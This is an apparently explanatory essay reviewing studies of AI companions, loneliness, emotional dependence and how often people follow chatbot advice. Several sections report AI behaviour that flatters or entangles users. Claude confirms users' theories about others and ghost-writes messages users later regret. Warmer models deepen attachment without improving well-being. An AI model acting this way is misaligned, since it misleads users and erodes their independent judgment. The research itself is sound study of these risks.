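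The danger from concentrated influence depends on whom the AI serves. If a chatbot serves the company that built it, better alignment makes it easier for the company to deliberately steer users. If it serves each user, that danger mostly disappears, but the chatbot could still unintentionally give millions of people the same wrong answer.

People would also need to know that an AI was well aligned, and they can't rely on the AI's own assurances. Someone has to test it, understand the results and be able to act on them. A society that gave up these abilities because its AI seemed trustworthy would struggle to find and fix the problem if it had misjudged the AI, or if the next version turned out to be different.

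## Whether AI companions make people lonelier and more dependent

Turkle predicts that people who get used to undemanding company will find other people harder to bear. Defenders of AI companions reply that a chatbot is better than silence for someone with nobody to call. Researchers have begun to test both ideas in experiments lasting 15 minutes to four weeks and surveys lasting about a year. Most of the experiments find that chatbots relieve loneliness briefly or have no effect on it. The surveys tend to find that people who turn to chatbots for company are worse off than other people, and some find that they become even worse off over time.

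### Why the question is hard to settle

Lonely people are more likely to seek out an AI companion, so users would be lonelier than other people even if companions had no effect, and could be lonelier even if companions helped. Suppose lonely people score 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale and everyone else scores 30, and a chatbot lowers each user's score by 5. If only the lonely people use it, users will average 55 and non-users 30. A survey comparing the two groups would then make the chatbot look harmful.

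Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring loneliness first and then following the same people. But they can't correct for events they don't know about. If a woman's partner left her in March, she would probably be lonelier and talk to her chatbot more in May than in January. Surveys in those two months would record both changes but not the breakup that caused them.

Random assignment solves both problems, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. However, experimenters usually assign only a little use, such as ten minutes a day, and stop after a few weeks. Critics worry about people who decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot and continue for years. It also matters when researchers ask about loneliness, since someone can feel less lonely at the end of a chat but as lonely as before by the next morning.

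### Relief right after a chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence that companions help. In April 2023, the researchers had online workers spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion built on GPT-3, chatting with another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after a chat with either the companion or a person, and rose by 5 points among people who did nothing.

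The first two changes were small, with standardized effects of about 0.25. A standardized effect is a change divided by the usual spread between people, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Loneliness fell by 3 points among the 37 people who watched YouTube, which narrowly missed statistical significance in such a small group, so the experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot reduces loneliness more than watching videos does. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when they included them.

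A larger experiment in May 2024 helps explain the relief. De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and an assistant that avoided emotional replies lowered it by 2.1. A chatbot limited to arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no difference. The companion's advantage over the limited chatbot was a medium effect (0.50). People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Warmth therefore seems to matter more than having something to talk to.

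Asking people about loneliness before a chat might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. The researchers checked this by asking another 713 people only at the end. Companion users were still 11 points less lonely than people who had used the limited chatbot.

In their longest experiment, 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, but the benefit didn't build up over the week. Loneliness declined in both groups, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Most of the relief had apparently gone by the next day, since users began each new chat about as lonely as the comparison group, which averaged between 33 and 37 on days two, three and five.

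### Strangers and word games

If the relief fades overnight, a study that measures loneliness over a longer period should find little benefit, as *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) did. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow student they had never met, chat with an AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. They had designed the chatbot to be ideally supportive, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

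New students are surrounded by people who also want friends, and a stranger who texts them every day may become one. A widower who can't sleep has fewer people to talk to. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots are a poor substitute for available people than that they are useless to someone isolated. Fortune (2026) describes a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That is encouraging, but it would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot helped if similar people without it had stayed as lonely as before.

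In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The two groups didn't differ significantly in social health or relationships.

People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. Participants judged the size of this effect themselves, and the measure counted helpful and harmful changes alike. The finding suggests that people who want company more are more open to influence from a companion, but it doesn't show whether that influence is good for them.

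### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. Participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

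In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. An engaging voice didn't make people measurably more dependent than plain text did, and talking about personal problems didn't make them measurably lonelier than talking about something else. Every participant used a chatbot, so we can't tell from this trial whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

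Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so this finding doesn't establish that more chatting causes more loneliness. For example, a participant who has to talk for five minutes a day might lose a close friend in the second week and start talking for forty. That person will be lonelier at the end of the month than someone who kept to five minutes, but the chatbot may not have contributed to the difference.

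Heavy use might still have caused some of the harm. To find out, researchers would also have to randomly assign how long people use the AI each day, for example by limiting some to five minutes and others to an hour. Even if people set aside the full hour, researchers could hardly make them confide in the AI for that long.

### Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer and colder models

Researchers can control a companion's warmth more easily than people's use of it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set out to vary that warmth precisely. The figures on how many British adults use AI for emotional support came from the sign-up questionnaire for this AISI trial.

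A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues trained one more list of numbers, a steering vector, from pairs of replies in which one sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Relationship-seeking replies joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and took an interest in the user. Adding the vector to the activations in one of the model's middle layers shifts its replies toward this style:

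new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the dose. The researchers used five doses on the model Llama-3.1-70B: −1 (the coldest and most formal), −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1 (the warmest). They estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama-3.1-70B at a dose of 0.28.

The researchers steered models rather than instructing them to be warm because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

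Between April and June 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether each person discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could use summaries of earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who began the conversations finished the trial.

#### Liking and wanting

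Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette without enjoying it much. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same separation. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the model was. Every Friday they rated, among other things, how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

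In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm models more helpful.

Wanting showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over the month, sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. This sadness rose over time in every group, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Over time, they also felt less understood by the model. People who had used warm models were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

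People's liking for the model, attachment to it and wish for more companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, below the maximum, perhaps because the warmest version was embarrassingly friendly. The typical 2025 model was over halfway to that peak, and Kirk and colleagues found that models had been getting warmer each year.

Reliance, which here meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it said, depended more on the topic than on the AI's warmth. Personal conversations raised reliance by almost 9 points compared with talk about policy, while warmth raised it by less than 3. Memory had little effect. Participants clearly noticed when the model drew on earlier conversations, but this didn't make them like it more. They had only four weeks of short chats to lose, much less than Chen and colleagues' interviewees, who described distress when an AI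 lost its memory of them.

After everything else was finished, the researchers also offered people a chance to say goodbye to the model, which took a little of their own time. About 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. People weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, and saying goodbye may reflect politeness as well as attachment.

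#### How many people became dependent

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by changes in how much they liked and wanted the AI. About 45% came to like and want it more, and 18% liked and wanted it less. Another 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation.

They estimate that one additional person fell into this last group for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. When people also had personal conversations, as they would with a real companion, it was one additional person for every 11.

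"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Every participant was placed in one of the four groups, so a slight rise in sadness and a slight fall in liking could put someone in the last group, even if they had never neglected a friend or failed to stop using the AI. The trial shows that warmth can move people toward dependence, but not how many become dependent.

#### No gain in well-being

People were in a slightly better mood right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, people who had used warm models were no healthier emotionally or socially than people who had used cold ones. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a difference much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

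People assigned to personal conversations ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy. But compared with people who had only one session, those who had personal conversations were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have gained by using the time differently, rather than harmed them. The comparison with the one-session group, again, was not randomized.

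The trial is the best evidence so far on the effects of warmth, but it is weaker evidence about companions as people use them in late 2026. Llama-3.1-70B was far less capable than today's leading models, and researchers paid participants to text with it for a few minutes a day. Current assistants can store years of conversation, speak aloud and carry out tasks. These features could strengthen attachment or just make the tool more useful, and we can't tell which from a month-long trial of an older model.

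### Following real users

Surveys of people who chose their own companions cover what the experiments leave out, but they support weaker conclusions about causes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Of those surveyed, 237 also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

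Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or partner. Those who named companionship as their main reason had lower well-being than other users. The gap was about as large as the one between single users and everyone else. It was wider among people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot, but these two results appeared only when the researchers relied on users' stated main reason.

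People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots made up for missing friends, because having few friends did not appear to matter any less to the well-being of people who used chatbots this way.

Yet more intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being in the survey. The intensity scale partly measures how proud people are of using chatbots and how much they have made them part of daily life, so it may reflect enthusiasm as well as time spent. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that unhappy people may be the ones who seek companionship from chatbots and use them heavily. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers suspect that confiding in a chatbot helps less than confiding in a friend because the chatbot has no secrets to share in return.

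Much the same team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Use at the start didn't directly predict well-being a year later. People who were still using chatbots intensively, for company or to confide, had slightly lower well-being than expected from their earlier answers. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link between intensive use and lower well-being.

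This fits Turkle's worry that companions crowd out people, but the effect was tiny. Users one standard deviation higher in intensity had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people. The researchers also measured continued use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they couldn't tell which changed first. Someone whose friends moved away during the year, for example, would see less of them, feel worse and perhaps talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same data.

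In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) can better judge whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, because they surveyed people every four months for a year. They had 2,149 participants from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, notes that social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so not all of these people wanted company.

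People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. But the second result came from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but more use didn't predict lower connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn says that social connection is a more stable trait, so any change would be harder to detect. That is plausible, but the isolation result could also be due to chance, since a single question is a noisier measure. Dunn and Dunigan Folk call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the pattern a "spiral", because other events could be making people both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

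*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned Replika. It also compared them with the posts of similar people. Afterwards, Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

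The researchers also interviewed 18 users. Many had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. If a breakup led someone to download Replika, their posts would probably have become sadder even without the app. Matching people on their earlier posts can't account for a breakup that happened around the time they started using the app. Some interviewees also used Replika to rehearse difficult conversations, for example with a supervisor, which would bring them closer to people.

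### From recipes to confidences

Ines began by asking for recipes and later mentioned her sister, though she had never been looking for a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional dependence often begins this way. For example, someone asks for help with an apology and reveals that they feel guilty. The chatbot's kind response pleasantly surprises them, so they turn to it sooner next time. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, which begins with a shared task and becomes personal without anyone planning it.

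Their argument has two parts: people start using AI for emotional support without intending to, and the experience then changes whom they prefer to confide in. For the first part, they cite an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, in which many users hadn't set out to find one. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many users of general assistants turn to them for emotional support within a few days, even without intending to. In Kirk and colleagues' sign-up questionnaire, most people who had used AI for emotional support had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion. This is consistent with unplanned use, but it could also be because lonely people deliberately opened the app they already had.

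Zhang and colleagues' follow-up offers better evidence, because it measured the same people twice. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they had already used them that way. However, they had all chosen Character.AI, which attracts people partly by offering companionship. Folk and Dunn followed a broader population for a year and found no significant change in average social use. Some people evidently come to confide in AI over time, but there is no sign that people in general do.

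Shi and colleagues use the MIT and OpenAI trial to study the change in preferences. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations produced smaller changes in the same direction, and impersonal ones produced almost none. Because topics were assigned at random, this is fairly good evidence that confiding in AI makes it more attractive as a confidant.

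But the participants who had personal conversations did so because the researchers told them to. Preferring AI on a questionnaire also doesn't mean calling friends less often, and the same trial found no significant difference between its groups in time spent with other people or in emotional dependence. Behavior may take longer than a month to change. Or people may have learned that a chatbot is better at personal conversation than they had thought, and begun using it without talking to other people any less.

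### Comparing the results

| Study | Design | Length | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single chat | Random assignment to a caring companion or one of two plainer chatbots | 15 minutes | 1,381 adults | Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion, 2.1 with the assistant and not at all with the limited chatbot |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | Random assignment to a companion or to reporting loneliness only | 7 days | 676 adults who finished | Less lonely right after chatting, but the gap didn't grow |
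| Li and colleagues | Random assignment to a peer, a chatbot or a journal | 2 weeks | 296 new students | Only texting a peer reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Random assignment to Replika or word games | 21 days | 183 adults | No significant overall effect on social health or relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | Random assignment to text or voice, and to a type of topic | 4 weeks | 981 adults | No significant effect of condition; people who chose to use it more did worse |
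| Kirk and colleagues | Random assignment to warmer or colder models | 4 weeks | 2,028 UK adults | Warmth increased attachment, but not well-being |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | One survey, with donated chats | One point in time | 1,131 US Character.AI users | Companionship use went with lower well-being |
| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | Two surveys | About 12 months | 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users | Continued use went with less time with people and slightly lower well-being |
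| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys | 12 months | 2,149 adults in four countries | Isolation predicted use; use predicted isolation on one of two measures |
| *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* | Reddit posts before and after, with comparison groups; 18 interviews | 2 years | Nearly 2,000 Replika users | More signs of loneliness and depression after starting |

The short experiments and the long surveys can both be right. Painkillers relieve pain, yet the people who take the most are in more pain than average, mainly because pain is why they take them. Similarly, a chat can relieve loneliness for an evening, and the people who chat most can still be the loneliest. Folk and Dunn's data support this explanation, since isolation predicted later chatbot use on both of their measures.

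But taking painkillers too often can itself cause headaches, and companions could likewise worsen loneliness if they replace something better. As the trial with students shows, a student loses little by spending an evening with a chatbot instead of a journal, but loses more if the chatbot replaces a fellow student who would have texted back. Ines probably loses nothing by talking to her chatbot at three in the morning, but she may lose a good deal if she talks to it at eight in the evening instead of ringing her sister, even if she feels equally comforted.

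A chatbot can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. If Ines used her chatbot this way before calling her sister, she would get more of the practice that Turkle thinks people need.

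The evidence that companions make people more attached is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people lonelier. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm the companion was and found that warmth made people sadder to stop and keener to continue, but no better off. The experiments give little reason to expect that chatting for a few minutes a day for a month will make an average adult much lonelier, but they can't rule out harm to someone who confides in a companion for two hours a night over several years. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or hurt severely lonely people, who have the most to gain from a companion and may have the most to lose.

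### A trial that could decide it

A decisive trial would recruit people who want an AI companion but don't yet have one, including many who are very lonely. Researchers would randomly assign them to get a current companion app with memory and voice, a human to text, or a place on a waiting list. The trial would include the human group because the value of a companion depends on the alternatives. It would last at least a year, and users would choose how much to talk. Researchers would then compare everyone offered the companion with everyone on the waiting list, regardless of how much they used it, so that heavy users' choices couldn't distort the result.

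Researchers could ask about loneliness at random moments, not just after a chat, and record how often participants saw other people. They could also ask a friend or relative whether the participant had become harder to reach. To measure dependence, they could suspend the companion for two weeks near the end of the study and see who struggled and who called a friend.

Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80% probability takes about 1,570 people in each group. Many people on the waiting list would also confide in ChatGPT. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other used a chatbot for company, the difference between the groups would shrink to 40% of the true effect, and the trial would need about six times as many people. Academic researchers would struggle to pay for that. A company with millions of users could do it for much less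 by giving a random half of them a chatbot with a warmer personality or a longer memory and letting outside researchers publish the results, though this would test the feature and not companionship as a whole.

Researchers would also need to watch for participants in distress and stop the study early if one group did clearly worse. If the companion group ended the year lonelier and saw less of other people, the argument that a chatbot is better than nothing would fail for people like them. If they were no lonelier and saw their friends as often, Turkle's prediction would look wrong for adults, although she could still argue that a year is short compared with growing up with an AI companion.

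## Whether people let AI make their decisions, and what follows

Altman worried about young people who do whatever ChatGPT says. Following its advice is much harder to observe than asking for it, because people usually act after closing the chat and may not know for months whether they are glad they followed the advice.

### Three in four say they followed the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with people a few weeks after a chat with GPT-4o to ask what they had done. In July 2025 the researchers, most of them at AISI, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered some questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in one of nine randomly assigned conditions.

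Eight of the conditions came from switching three instructions to the model on or off in every combination. The first told it to emphasize safety, the second told it to suggest concrete actions rather than give general advice, and the third supplied the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth condition, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest instead of a problem.

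About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had only chatted about a hobby.

The control figure makes the headline result much less striking. GPT-4o volunteered advice even about hobbies, and most people said they had acted on it. They may have, since trying a new board game or a different walk takes little effort, but people may also tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed advice. The 75.6% probably includes both people who followed the advice and people who only said they did.

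The gap of 16 percentage points is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to discuss either a problem or a hobby. But it may not mean that people defer to AI more about problems, because GPT-4o also gave much more advice in those conversations. Suppose people act on one suggestion in five, whatever the subject. Someone who gets four suggestions will act on at least one of them 59% of the time, and someone who gets six will do so 74% of the time. These invented numbers are close to the trial's results, so more advice could produce a similar gap even if people were equally willing to follow advice about problems and hobbies.

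Nobody checked what participants had done, and some may have followed advice that matched their existing plans. A woman who already meant to see her doctor, and heard the same from GPT-4o, could honestly report that she had followed its advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, avoids both problems by randomly varying what the AI recommends and measuring how much of the difference shows up in people's portfolios. For example, if the AI advises one group to put 60% of its savings in shares and another group 40%, and the groups end up with 55% and 45%, half of the recommended difference has shown up. Researchers could hardly randomize advice about whether to end a marriage.

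Of the three instructions, only personal details reliably changed how many people said they followed the advice, raising the share slightly from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use, since their version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had personal details only from a questionnaire. Assistants in late 2026 can draw on years of conversation. In this trial, more experienced users were slightly more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, though long experience could also teach people when to ignore it.

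### Serious problems and small effects

People did not become noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems.

Luettgau and colleagues worry that users fail to adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. By Raz's test, Ines should be slower to defer about her marriage than about her train. But following high-stakes advice isn't always overreliance. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pains to go to hospital, he should go because the stakes are high. The researchers also didn't control how serious people's problems were, so people with severe problems may have differed from the others in many ways.

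Most of the advice seems to have been sound. A second model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these replies. The trial is therefore evidence that people say they follow reasonable advice, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed and rejected bad advice.

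The advice did not make people measurably happier. Right after the chat, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the two groups felt about the same. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who ignored it, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

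This is a modest finding, because a 20-minute conversation is a small part of what happens to someone in three weeks, and the benefits of a career change may take a year to appear. The control group also had a pleasant chat with the same AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether asking AI is better than asking a friend or no one. The trial does show that we can't assume advice is doing people good just because they act on it.

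### Beliefs, values and actions

General well-being is a crude measure of whether advice helped someone, since a person can feel fine after doing something she doesn't believe in. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions, instead uses a standard called situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

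Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- Her beliefs might be wrong. An AI could lead her to think that the land is poor scrub when endangered species live there.
- Her value judgment might not be her own. She could know what lives in the forest, but let the AI pressure her into ranking economic growth above it.
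- Her action might not fit her values. She could know about the forest and want to save it, but be short of time and ask the AI to write her comment to the planners, and the comment might not express her position.

The value judgment is the hardest of these to assess. A good argument for growth might change her mind, and then the new judgment would be hers. An outsider reading the conversation can see that she changed her mind but can't easily tell whether she was persuaded or pressured.

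The definition also leaves out much of what critics of dependence care about. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, because he can still get where he wants to go. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself either. So Mill would object if Ines let an AI plan her whole life, even if every plan fitted her values, but Sharma and colleagues would not.

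### Potential and actual harm

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a doctor's potential to harm a patient, which is always there because the doctor decides which drugs the patient can have and shapes what the patient understands about the illness. Actual harm depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider to be in their interest. Similarly, if Ines has Claude write every message to Tomas, the potential is high, but by this standard she hasn't been harmed if each message says what she would have wanted to say.

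The researchers had Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The models found severe potential for the person to form false beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the person to adopt the AI's value judgments, or to act in ways that don't fit their own values, was rarer, though each of these appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the rate for false beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

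These averages include programming, which made up about 40% of conversations and rarely raised a concern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. All these rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human rater's, but the scale has only four steps, and a single step separates "moderate" from "severe".

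The most common danger to people's beliefs came from Claude confirming their theories, often about what somebody else was thinking, rather than from Claude making things up. The most common danger to their actions came from Claude writing complete scripts for them. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending. The users seem to have sent the messages with little or no change, then come back for the next one. This is very close to Ines's arrangement with Tomas, except that these users still had to send the messages themselves.

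The researchers looked for signs of actual harm within the same conversation. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users evidently felt the concern about authorship that Scanlon describes.

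Regret is an unreliable measure, though. Most users who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Others may have come to regret a message a week later but had no reason to go back and tell Claude. The researchers therefore think their figures are probably too low. Errors could also run in the other direction, since someone whose relationship was already failing might blame the last message for ending it.

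### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will complain about broken code, and personal conversations will make up more of the rated conversations. A shift toward personal topics explains part of the rise, but not all of it, because the rate also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and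 the researchers don't attribute it to either model. It is some evidence that riskier conversations became more common among people who leave ratings, but weak evidence about everyone else.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with this potential more often than to conversations in general, which matters because companies train models partly on what users approve of. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average only when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. The method partly explains that last result, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Still, the pattern suggests that a user's approval at the end of a chat is poor evidence that the chat served them well.

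### Asking for a verdict

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, study an earlier step, the way in which people put personal questions to AI. They distinguish between asking it for an answer, as people once asked an oracle, and asking it for help in reaching one. They divide personal questions into four tasks, each with one role of either kind:

| Task | AI as oracle | AI as aid |
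|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
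| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

People who ask an AI an oracle question don't always let it decide. Ines might ask whether she should forgive her sister, read the answer and feel sure that it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss revealed what they already wanted. A chatbot's answer could likewise show Ines what she wants, but if the chatbot has picked up on her leanings, it may just repeat them.

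The researchers recruited 52 American users of ChatGPT or Claude, who donated their chat histories, totaling 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. A language model sorted the messages into the eight roles, or into none if they weren't personal questions. In a separate check, it agreed with each of two human experts a little under three quarters of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. People nearly always asked for an answer when they wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, but they were more evenly split when choosing what to do or writing a message.

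The donors asked a growing share of their personal questions in oracle form. Within each person, the odds of doing so rose by about 35% to 40% a year, enough to take someone from 60% of personal questions to about 68% in one year. But oracle questions did not rise significantly as a share of all their messages. The number of messages the donors sent roughly doubled each year, and they asked for ghost-writing less often. When writing requests are excluded, oracle questions did make up a growing share of all messages. In a much larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, the share of oracle questions among all messages did not change significantly. The evidence suggests that these 52 people asked AI for more verdicts largely because they used it more for everything, but it is too limited to support a claim about users in general.

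#### What people think they do

Before seeing the results, the donors ranked the ways they thought they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they put "decision-maker" third, when it was actually first, and "deliberator" second, when it was second to last. In about half the cases where an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent uses, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out. People may make similar errors in any survey that asks how much they depend on AI.

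Of the donors, 92% agreed that the report on their own history was accurate, though they might have understood the roles differently from how the model applied them when sorting their messages. Many were surprised by the report. When asked how their AI use compared with what they would ideally want, 25 said it was about right, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, and four said less. When the researchers invited them to name one change, 19 said they would ask for fewer verdicts. One had noticed that they tended to let AI decide during stressful periods and work things out alone once life was calmer.

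These are some of the best data on what users want, but the researchers' wording may have influenced the answers. Their report labeled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people like to see themselves in the first description. The donors were also unusual. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified for the study finished it, and those already uneasy about their habits may have been keener to see a report on them.

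#### Models that take sides

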